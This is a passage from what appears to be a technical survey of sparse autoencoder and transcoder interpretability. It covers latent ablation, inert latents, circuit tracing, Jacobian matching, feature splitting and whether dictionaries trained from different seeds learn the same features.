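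In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful edits by standard methods relied on out-of-range neurons. That is encouraging, but the check for out-of-range neurons detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed in range. It also covered only MLP neurons at the last token, and the edits were patches and trained directions, not SAE latents.

The results suggest caution about searching for an edit that works. When Liu and Chen trained DAS directions on models with planted pathways that were visible in individual neurons, 81–100% of DAS's successes in the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. An SAE trained only to reconstruct activations doesn't optimize its latents for the effect of editing them. But picking the most effective latent out of thousands could reintroduce some of the problem, so the final test should use new prompts and check the later layers.

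### Effects that vary with the context

Removing a latent always subtracts the same direction from the activation, scaled by the latent's value. The effect on the output can still differ from prompt to prompt, because later attention and MLP layers combine that change with the rest of the context.

Hoang and colleagues measured how much the effect of ablating a latent differs between contexts. They ablated the same latent in up to 64 contexts, recorded the change in the logits of all possible next tokens each time, and compared the directions of these changes. They used three SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents.

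One group of latents came from the RAVEL test for editing a city's country. Of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 had effects consistently in one direction (5, 14 and 6 in the three SAEs), though a latent for France might be expected to have much the same effect wherever it fires. Another 14–36%, depending on the SAE, had effects confined to a few directions. Most of the rest had diffuse effects or fitted none of the study's categories.

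A second group of 239 latents fired consistently in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. Their effects were even less uniform. Of the 80 that fitted any category, 74 had diffuse effects and only three had a single direction.

Lee and colleagues count inconsistent effects among the reasons that many claims about features are hard to falsify. That is fair if the claim is that a latent promotes a fixed set of words, but a faithful latent can also have inconsistent effects on the vocabulary. For example, if a latent stands for "copy the word that came next last time", ablating it should lower the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The nine latents in the labeling task came from the group with inconsistent effects, and ablating them together reliably damaged the model's answers.

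To avoid this problem, researchers should state the expected effect in terms of the proposed variable before running the test. For a copying latent, they should measure the logit of whichever word the model should copy. They should also report how the effect varies across prompts, since an average can hide cases where it reverses. The figures from Hoang and colleagues depend on their thresholds and come from one layer of one model, but they make it unsafe to assume that one steering direction will work everywhere.

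### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Ablating a latent also has zero effect if the latent was never on. In the audit *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026), Bal looked for such latents in a toy model that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions. After training, the model represented the 22 most important features well and dropped the other ten.

Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the most similar decoder direction. Bal then presented each feature alone 500 times and ablated its matched latent. Bal calls a latent inert if it never fires when its feature is present. Of the 22 matched latents, 17 were inert in a deliberately degraded SAE, compared with two in a well-trained one.

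The 17 come from all 22 matched pairs, so the audit's abstract is wrong to describe them as "77% of features passing a standard recovery bar", a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Bal reports only one of the 17, with a similarity of 0.92, as above the bar. Most of the others were poor matches. In a later run with stricter control of numerical differences, 18 features in the degraded SAE passed the bar, and three of their latents (17%) were inert. In the well-trained SAE, all 22 passed and two were inert. The defensible finding is that a few latents with almost perfect directions never fire, even in a good SAE.

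Bal attributes the inert latents to two causes. One is structural inertness, which occurs when the model stores two features in opposite directions, as in the earlier example h = f₁ − f₂. The SAE learns a latent for one direction, and its encoder passes only positive values, so the latent fires for one feature but not the other. In the well-trained SAE, a single latent was the best match for two such features. It fired on every sample of the first and none of the second, although its direction matched the second feature with a similarity of 0.9997.

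This happens partly because the matching rule ignores the sign of the similarity, so it treats opposite directions as equally good matches. The audit also tests only the closest latent, so another latent might fire for the silent feature. Better training would not remove structural inertness, but checking the sign would reveal it without any experiment.

Competitive inertness occurs when a latent points in the right direction but falls below the TopK cutoff whenever its feature appears. Bal found this only in the degraded SAE, and the one case in the later run was so close to the cutoff that rounding differences between computers decided whether it counted. (Feature absorption, a later subject, is a different cause of silence.)

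Steering can change a feature even when structural inertness makes ablation ineffective. Ablating the shared latent had no effect on the silent feature, but when Bal forced the latent to a negative value, that feature's output rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. All five opposite pairs across the two SAEs behaved this way, with ratios of 143 to 310. A latent can therefore be excellent for steering a feature but useless for detecting it. Because the encoder never produces negative values, successful steering here is no evidence of how the latent normally behaves.

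Bal repeated the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. Because nobody knows GPT-2's true features, Bal estimated a direction for each concept from eight prompts about it and eight others, and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Seven of the 83 concepts had a matching latent, and one of those seven latents was inert.

That is too small a sample to estimate how common inert latents are. With one case in seven, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from below 1% to 58%, and this accounts for chance but not for the choice of layer, SAE and concepts. The estimated directions are also doubtful. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which may mean the directions share something unrelated to their topics.

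### From single latents to circuits

Testing one latent at a time does not show how its effect reaches the output. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to chains of latents. A sparse feature circuit is a graph whose nodes are latents at different points in the model and whose edges are the effects of earlier latents on later ones. The error terms are also nodes, and if much of an effect passes through them, the dictionary has missed part of the computation.

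Testing an edge between two latents requires two edits: ablating the earlier latent and holding the later one at its original value. Suppose latent a has the value 1, a later latent b equals 2a, and the output is 3b + a. The output is then 7, and ablating a alone reduces it to 0. If researchers ablate a but hold b at 2, the output falls only to 6. So 6 of the 7 units of a's effect pass through b, and the other 1 reaches the output directly.

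A model has far too many pairs of latents to test them all this way. Gradient attribution can pick out promising edges, which interventions can then confirm. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that some published circuit diagrams include edges based on weaker evidence, such as latents firing together or having similar directions, and they ask researchers to state how they obtained each edge.

Marks and colleagues also used their circuits to improve a classifier. In their method, SHIFT, a person reads the labels of the latents in the classifier's circuit and ablates those that seem irrelevant to the task. The classifier generalized better after the ablation. This supports the editing claim for those latents as a group and suggests that their labels were accurate enough to guide the choice.

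Following a chain can expose a dormant pathway that testing only the output would miss. In the three-number example, suppose a later latent reads the third number and fires on input A. After the patch from A into B, the output matches A's, but the third number is still zero, so the later latent stays off. If the patched latent were part of the normal computation, the later latent would have fired too.

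## When a dictionary imitates a computation by a different mechanism

An SAE describes the activation at a single point in a model. It doesn't show how an MLP layer turns earlier latents into later ones, because the layer's nonlinearity mixes their effects. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to compute the layer's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as SAEs in sparsity and interpretability. But a transcoder can produce the layer's output by a different mechanism from the one the layer uses.

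### From states to computations

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but its training loss compares the output ŷ with what the MLP computes from the input x, not with x itself:

E[‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁]

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that moving from SAEs to transcoders is a more radical change than it looks. If an SAE's latents have clear meanings and add up to the activation, they validly describe what it contains, even if they are a poor guide to what the model does next. A transcoder's latents are supposed to be the steps by which the layer turns its input into its output. But a transcoder can match the layer's outputs by a different method, just as two programs can sort the same list in different ways. It is mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the layer. An unfaithful transcoder may still be accurate on its training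 data, but it can go wrong on other inputs.

### A latent that memorizes one input

Olah's toy layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

In the training data, each number is usually zero and otherwise falls at random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the right latents, two for each number, one for its positive part and one for its negative part.

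Olah then replaced 5% of the training data with copies of one point, p, which is 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a new latent, which contributes

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. (Here λ is the latent's input weight and b its threshold.) This latent fires on p and writes p. The layer has no special treatment of p, so the transcoder has memorized something that the model didn't. Such latents appeared only when the data repeated a point and training penalized active latents, and their strength depended on the product of the two. In a language model that really had memorized a repeated passage, a latent of this kind could be faithful.

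In an example with invented numbers, three inputs are never negative, so the ReLU(−x) latents stay off. The faithful transcoder has one latent per input. The memorizing one adds the latent ReLU(2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 5), which writes (1, 1, 1). It also changes its latent for x₁ to ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), and the other two in the same way, so that only the new latent is active at p, instead of three. Olah observed a similar rotation in the trained transcoder.

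| Input | Correct output | Active latents, faithful | Active latents, memorizing | Output, memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 3 | 1 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) |
| (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | 3 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

On the repeated point, the memorizing transcoder gives the right answer with one latent instead of three. If that point makes up 5% of the data, L0 falls by about 0.1. But the transcoder is wrong on nearby points, and at (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) it outputs zero. These errors would rarely show up in ordinary test data. If each input is nonzero 5% of the time, independently of the others, only 0.7% of ordinary points have two or more nonzero inputs, and the transcoder is exactly right on the rest.

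### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The two transcoders agree at p but respond differently to small changes there. The Jacobian is the table of these responses, where the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j rises. At p, the true layer's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, since each output depends only on its own input. The memorizing transcoder's Jacobian has a 2 in all nine entries.

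Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the Jacobians to the training loss, which is called Jacobian matching:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

In the example, the three diagonal entries are each off by 1 and the other six by 2, so the penalty is 3 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 27. The idea has some theoretical support. A ReLU layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active neuron, and each term combines that neuron's input and output weights. The Jacobians at many data points therefore reflect the layer's mechanism without depending on arbitrary details such as the order of the neurons.

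In a language model, the full table would have millions of entries. A method that needs less computation multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and measures the squared difference between the results. If the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average over many such vectors approaches the full penalty. For v = (1, 1, 1), the true layer gives (1, 1, 1) and the transcoder gives (6, 6, 6), a squared difference of 75. For v = (1, −1, 1), they give (1, −1, 1) and (2, 2, 2), a squared difference of 11. Of the eight vectors whose entries are all 1 or −1, two give 75 and six give 11, for an average of 27.

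When Olah added this penalty, the memorizing latent disappeared, although the latents for the first three inputs stayed slightly rotated.

A transcoder could evade the penalty with latents that have steep slopes but tiny values. For example, ReLU(10x − 9.99) is only 0.01 at x = 1, but its slope there is 10. Such a latent can correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to the output or to an L1 penalty. Olah found that a penalty closer to L0 helped, since L0 counts every active latent equally, whatever its value. Olah also suggests penalizing each latent's contribution to the Jacobian.

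Superposition makes a perfect match between a transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's undesirable. Suppose a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that each also help represent other features. When the feature is active, the layer's Jacobian should contain one strong response for that feature and nine weak ones from the neurons' other roles. The weak responses are interference caused by sharing neurons, and a transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would reproduce them.

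### How far a replacement can diverge

Olah asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting, and presents Jacobian matching as a sign of progress rather than an ideal solution. The toy model shows that a transcoder can be unfaithful within a single layer, but not how often this happens in a language model.

Training also limits how far the mechanisms can diverge, because each transcoder must match the model's true activations after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same program. The training requirement rules out a long detour through several layers, but it didn't prevent the memorizing latent, which needs only one step.

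The limit is weaker for the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed at Anthropic (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). A CLT latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. Suppose one layer computes b from a, and the next computes c from b. A CLT can use a single latent that reads a and writes both b and c. This gives the correct output at both layers with one active latent instead of two. But erasing b would remove c from the original model and not from the CLT.

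CLTs are partly designed to skip steps, because they merge latents that only repeat a concept from layer to layer. In one comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps with separate transcoders for each layer to 2.3 with a CLT. They also give an example where merging may hide real computation. On a prompt about capital cities, per-layer transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The CLT did not show this reinforcement, so it is unfaithful to the extent that the reinforcement occurs in the model.

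A recent CLT for Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, also favors early latents. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let training distribute 360 active latents per token across the layers. Layer 3 received an average of 13.8, even though it is easy to reconstruct, while the last layer received 0.9. The researchers attribute this to how easily an early latent can write to later layers. This distribution is compatible with skipped steps but doesn't demonstrate them.

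### How circuit tracing checks its replacement models

Circuit tracing replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders and studies the resulting replacement model. The simplest check is whether both models predict the same next token. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model had 10 million latents and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. On a set of prompts that excluded very easy predictions, its replacement model agreed with the original 50% of the time. Small errors at each layer can add up and change the predicted token.

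A local replacement model, built to study a particular prompt, adds back the error terms from that prompt and holds the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed. Its output matches the original model's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

Two scores measure how much of the explanation depends on those error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens through latents alone. The completeness score measures how much of the input to each important node comes from something other than an error term, so partly explained nodes still count toward it. On one example prompt, a CLT had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders. Zhuo and colleagues report that their method improves both scores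 over earlier CLT designs, although their CLT still leaves 27% of the variance unexplained. Neither score would expose the memorizing latent in the toy model, because that latent leaves no error at the repeated point and would therefore look like a complete explanation.

Perturbations are a better test of mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues ablated latents in 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later latents and those the graph predicted. However, they point out that when they freeze attention, these experiments are almost certain to confirm a latent's direct effects, because the graph and the model use the same fixed weights for them. Only the indirect effects, which pass through further MLPs, test whether the replacement has the right mechanism.

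They also made the same change to the local replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. At that similarity, the error can't be much below 0.36 (1 − 0.8²), so most of it comes from the direction of the response rather than its size. The discrepancies compounded over later layers, and errors in size became severe, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long chains. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse.

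Some studies check only whether the replacement's output matches the original model's. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. It concludes that poor decomposition can't explain why a certain kind of circuit was missing. Such close agreement makes large reconstruction errors unlikely, but a replacement that skipped or merged the circuit's steps could match the original's top token just as often.

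### Tests on trained models

Training on a computation seems to help a dictionary find the right directions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared transcoders and SAEs on a transformer whose MLP features are known. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's decoder directions. However, a direction with a similarity of 0.709 has only about half its squared length along the true one.

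In ordinary language models, researchers can compare a transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues did this for the 18-layer model in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. They found that larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output better but matched its Jacobian less well, which means a worse match to the mechanism, at least for small changes to the input.

Part of the mismatch is unavoidable. Each active latent adds one input direction and one output direction to the transcoder's Jacobian, so the Jacobian's rank, the number of independent directions it can respond to, is at most L0. In the toy example, the true Jacobian at p has rank 3. The memorizing transcoder has one active latent there, and its Jacobian has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the true one, the highest possible with a single latent. This limit depends on L0, not dictionary size, so it doesn't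 by itself explain the decline with scale.

Lindsey and colleagues propose replacing latents with a sparse set of linear transformations, each of which can respond to many directions. These transformations matched the Jacobian substantially better at the same L0. They may also suit computations such as addition, which transcoders break into a lookup table of latents for cases like "6 + 9 ends in 5". Other research suggests that models represent numbers in a geometric arrangement that allows simpler calculations.

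Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for the latents responsible for the match. In 13 public transcoders, they found "neuron features", latents whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. In late layers, these typically account for about half of all latent activations. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other latents together reached only about 0.05.

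This suggests that most latents that don't copy a neuron add little to the transcoder's account of the layer's mechanism. The low rank of the transcoder's Jacobian doesn't fully explain this, because in late layers, keeping only the layer's most active neurons matched the layer's Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did. However, the test covers only very small changes to the input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not check the same latents with larger interventions. Some latents that don't copy a neuron also have clear meanings. When they looked for latents that detect particular two-word phrases, the best latent's strongest example contained the right phrase 76% of the time, compared with almost never for neurons. They are unsure whether the model itself represents such phrases as features.

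Shabalin and Piotrowski have weaker evidence on CLTs. In two small models, they found that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but a latent that correctly captured a computation shared among several layers wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

The most direct evidence of a different mechanism comes from changing the conditions a replacement runs under. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for all four MLP layers of a 67-million-parameter model to preserve the model's output rather than each layer's activations. During training, some transcoders received the original model's activations as inputs, while others received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table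 shows how much the model's loss rose when each kind ran under each condition.

| Training inputs | Loss increase on original activations | Loss increase with accumulated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | As low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Activations with accumulated errors | 1.6–2.2 | As low as 0.32 |

The failure in the top row could be due to unfamiliar inputs. The failure in the bottom row is more informative, because a transcoder that approximated its MLP should work well on the activations that the MLP normally receives. These transcoders had instead learned to correct for one another's errors, which Bushnaq and colleagues call a compensatory strategy. Training each transcoder separately reduced the problem, but the loss still rose by 0.56–0.99 when the researchers inserted all four together. The result doesn't carry over directly to the CLTs used in circuit tracing, whose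 training targets each layer's activations.

Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the model's weights instead of imitating its layers. Their method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that, with a small remainder, add up to the original. It then learns which pieces are needed for a given input. A replacement built from those pieces keeps the model's own nonlinearities, and its loss increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under all the conditions they tried. The best transcoders were more accurate under the conditions they were trained for. The supposedly unneeded pieces should also be removable in any combination, but a determined search found combinations whose removal destroyed the model's predictions.

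## Feature splitting and whether there is one correct set of features

A concept that has one latent in a small dictionary can have several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues, who first described this feature splitting, found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain text. In a larger dictionary it split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. If the number of latents for a concept depends on the size of the dictionary, it is unclear which latents the model uses, or whether that question has a single answer.

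### Detecting a split

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied how Gemma 2 2B represents the first letter of a token. In one layer 0 Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, the encoder directions of two latents aligned with a linear probe for "starts with L". One latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on those that start with an uppercase "L".

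Their test for splitting uses a probe that can read only k latents. To choose these latents, they train a probe with an L1 penalty and keep the k latents with the largest weights. They then raise k from 1 to 15 and record the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They count a feature as split if allowing one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. For "L", F1 jumped when k, the number of latents allowed, went from 1 to 2, while for "N" it stayed nearly constant. They chose the threshold by inspecting such cases, where the jumps were between 0.05 and 0.1.

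Suppose, with invented numbers, that 85 of 100 tokens starting with "L" are lowercase and the rest are uppercase, and that each latent fires on exactly the tokens of its case. The lowercase latent alone has a precision of 100% and a recall of 85%, so its F1 is 0.92. Adding the uppercase latent raises F1 to 1, and this jump of 0.08 counts as a split. If only five of the 100 tokens were uppercase, the lowercase latent alone would score 0.974, and the jump of 0.026 would be too small to count. The test can therefore miss a split when one part of the concept is rare. It can also report a split where there is none, since adding a latent that is merely correlated with the concept may raise F1 too.

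### When splitting misleads

Chanin and colleagues point out that splitting is not necessarily a problem. Both "L" latents are easy to find, and for some purposes the pair is more useful than a single latent. Anyone who wants to detect the broader concept can check whether either latent fires.

The danger is that an analyst takes one fragment for the whole concept. Someone who found only the lowercase latent might label it "starts with L", because all its strongest examples fit that label. The latent would miss "London". Ablating it on "London" would also change nothing, since it doesn't fire there, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the first letter of that word. Similarly, a monitor that reads a latent for false statements about the past could miss false promises if those had a latent of their own. (In feature absorption, the next section's subject, the missed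 cases are harder to predict.)

A split also leaves open whether the resulting latents are faithful. An "uppercase L" latent can be faithful if some later part of the model responds specifically to an uppercase "L". If instead one part uses the token's first letter and another uses whether the token is capitalized, no part uses "uppercase L" as a single variable, and the latent is like the "blue square" latent. The probe's score would be the same in both cases because it depends only on when the latents fire.

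### Does faithfulness need a fixed list of features?

The definition of a faithful latent refers to a variable the model uses. A critic could object that this presupposes a fixed list of true features, and that no such list exists. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, see a similar assumption behind the hope of listing all of a model's features and then checking, for example, that the model will never lie.

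If there were a fixed list of features and SAEs could find it, larger dictionaries should only add detail to smaller ones, and dictionaries trained from different random seeds should contain the same latents. One latent should also be enough for each of the model's variables, which requires each variable to be a single direction. None of these expectations fully holds, but some of the failures come from how SAEs work and are weak evidence about the model.

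### What larger dictionaries add

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones).

One test of whether an SAE is complete was to insert latents from a larger SAE for GPT-2 Small into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the inserted latent is "novel", meaning it carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the latent repeats information the smaller SAE already had, and can replace the similar latents there instead of being added to them.

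In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest match in the smaller SAE has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error is 0.59 higher when this latent is active than when it is inactive, while the larger SAE's is 0.29 higher. Larger dictionaries therefore capture features that smaller ones miss, as well as adding detail to those they share.

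Larger SAEs also combine variables. Some of their latents resembled several latents in a smaller SAE. For example, a "blue square" latent would resemble separate latents for "blue" and "square".

To test whether SAE latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE", which reconstructs the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. It had 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 directions and used about four per direction. The direction for "Albert Einstein" broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

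This is good evidence that the directions share interpretable parts, but weaker evidence about what the model uses. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein direction may also have a part of its own. A later layer could also still use the whole combination as one variable, for example to retrieve Einstein's birthplace.

The novel latents could belong to a fixed list of features that is longer than the smaller dictionaries. The sparsity penalty favors the combined latents, and that penalty is part of training the SAE, not the language model. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

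### Dictionaries from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different random initial weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

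Only 42% of the latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. The proportion of latents without a match fell only slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting when it fired. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10. On average, though, latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had better descriptions.

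Agreement also depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 found over 90% of latents in common. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed, so similarities among those SAEs may partly reflect that shared seed.

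Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. That is fair, but it doesn't imply that the model has no definite features. An SAE's loss has many local minima, so training from different starting points can give different latents even if the model does have definite features. Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic data from a fixed list of features, and three of the four SAE designs still missed nearly all of them in one setting. Disagreement between seeds is therefore a better reason to doubt a particular latent than to doubt that features exist.

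### Good scores without the same latents

Benchmark scores can hide this disagreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens generally recovered very nearly the same share of the model's loss as the reference SAEs. Most other SAEBench scores varied but did not improve consistently with more data.

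The latents themselves were much less alike. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings paired a latent with the same reference latent, however weak the resemblance. "Shared" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
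| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

The pairing of two latents is weak evidence that they mean the same thing. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the first latent fired on medical topics and the second on mathematical expressions and code. The pairs may also result from the SAEs starting with the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both latents have the same index number, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had been different.

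They also prove that, under four assumptions, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data approaches the one trained on all of it as the amount of data grows. One assumption is identifiability, which means that all optimal solutions contain the same features, apart from their order. If it fails, two dictionaries can both be optimal and still differ, no matter how much data is used to train them.

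### Variables that fill a plane

Identifiability can fail when a variable needs more than one direction. Leask and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues, who found a cluster of GPT-2 latents whose combined activations form a cycle for weekday names. As a simplified example, suppose a model stores an angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ). Four latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) can reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at a time.

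The same four latents turned by 45° do equally well. If all angles are equally common, the two dictionaries also have the same average L1 penalty, so training doesn't favor either. Yet each latent in the second dictionary lies halfway between two latents in the first, with a similarity of 0.71 to both, so it has no clear counterpart. In three dimensions, two dictionaries can be equally accurate even though no latent in one has a similarity above 0.67 to any latent in the other, so they would share no latents by the standard of Paulo and Belrose.

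If a later layer adds three days by rotating the circle, it uses both coordinates. The plane that the latents span then represents the variable, but no single latent in either dictionary does.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a similar pattern across several models and SAE designs. For each latent, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in an independently trained SAE. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents had little individual effect and activated mostly on rare surface forms in the text, but they lay in low-dimensional subspaces that reappeared across seeds. In a synthetic model with known multidimensional features, SAEs also recovered the subspaces but not the same individual latents.

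Gerasimov and colleagues therefore explain part of the differences between seeds while still holding that the model has definite structure. Unstable latents have a weak effect on average, but they could still have a large effect on rare tokens.

### A reference dictionary for one task

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) presents a way to evaluate SAEs without assuming that one dictionary is correct. It uses a task in which GPT-2 completes a sentence with the recipient's name. Earlier research had identified three attributes that the model uses in this task: the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which of the two comes first.

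They built a supervised dictionary from these attributes. The vector for each value is the average activation a on prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts:

u(Mary) = E[a | the recipient is Mary] − E[a]

An activation is then roughly the overall average plus three such vectors, one per attribute. To change the recipient from John to Mary, they add u(Mary) − u(John). The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next token as with the real activation from a prompt about Mary.

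An SAE might not have a latent for "Mary", but a different set of latents could serve just as well. So the test searches for up to two changes, each adding or removing an active latent, that bring the activation closest to the real one for the new prompt. A dictionary with one latent for every combination of the three attributes could pass by replacing nearly the whole activation. To detect this, the test also measures how much of the original activation each edit removes.

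Ordinary ReLU SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs were competitive with it, as was another recent design to a lesser extent, especially when any active latents could be used in the test, not just those whose firing best matched the attribute. SAEs with decoder directions frozen at random values did significantly worse, so the learned directions mattered here.

The result supports the view that different dictionaries can give similar control over the same variables. But the successful SAEs were trained on activations from this one task, which uses fixed sentence templates. ReLU SAEs trained on ordinary web text did even worse than the task-specific ones. The method also requires researchers to know the relevant attributes in advance, and nobody has such a list for an open-ended behavior like deception.

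### Faithful at different levels of detail

A latent can be faithful even if there is no single correct set of features. One part of a model may use the feature "starts with L" while another uses "starts with an uppercase L". Latents for both would then be faithful, and a small dictionary with the first would be no more correct than a large one with the second. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

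This reply could make faithfulness too easy to claim, since someone might say that any odd latent describes the model at some level. But the use claim still rules out many of these latents, including the one for v in the invented model that reads only u.

The circle is a harder case because the evidence cannot favor one latent over a rotated version of it. Researchers would have to make their claim about the whole plane and test it by ablating or patching the plane as a unit. They would also lose much of the appeal of SAEs, which is that each latent can be labeled and examined separately.

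### The case for neurons

Using a model's own neurons avoids the problem of seeds, because everyone who studies that model gets the same neurons. The model's weights determine what each neuron responds to and how it affects later layers. But researchers turned to dictionaries largely because neurons seemed polysemantic. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

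*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread this evidence. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to gradual growth during training. For example, one neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Without the middle step, "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated.

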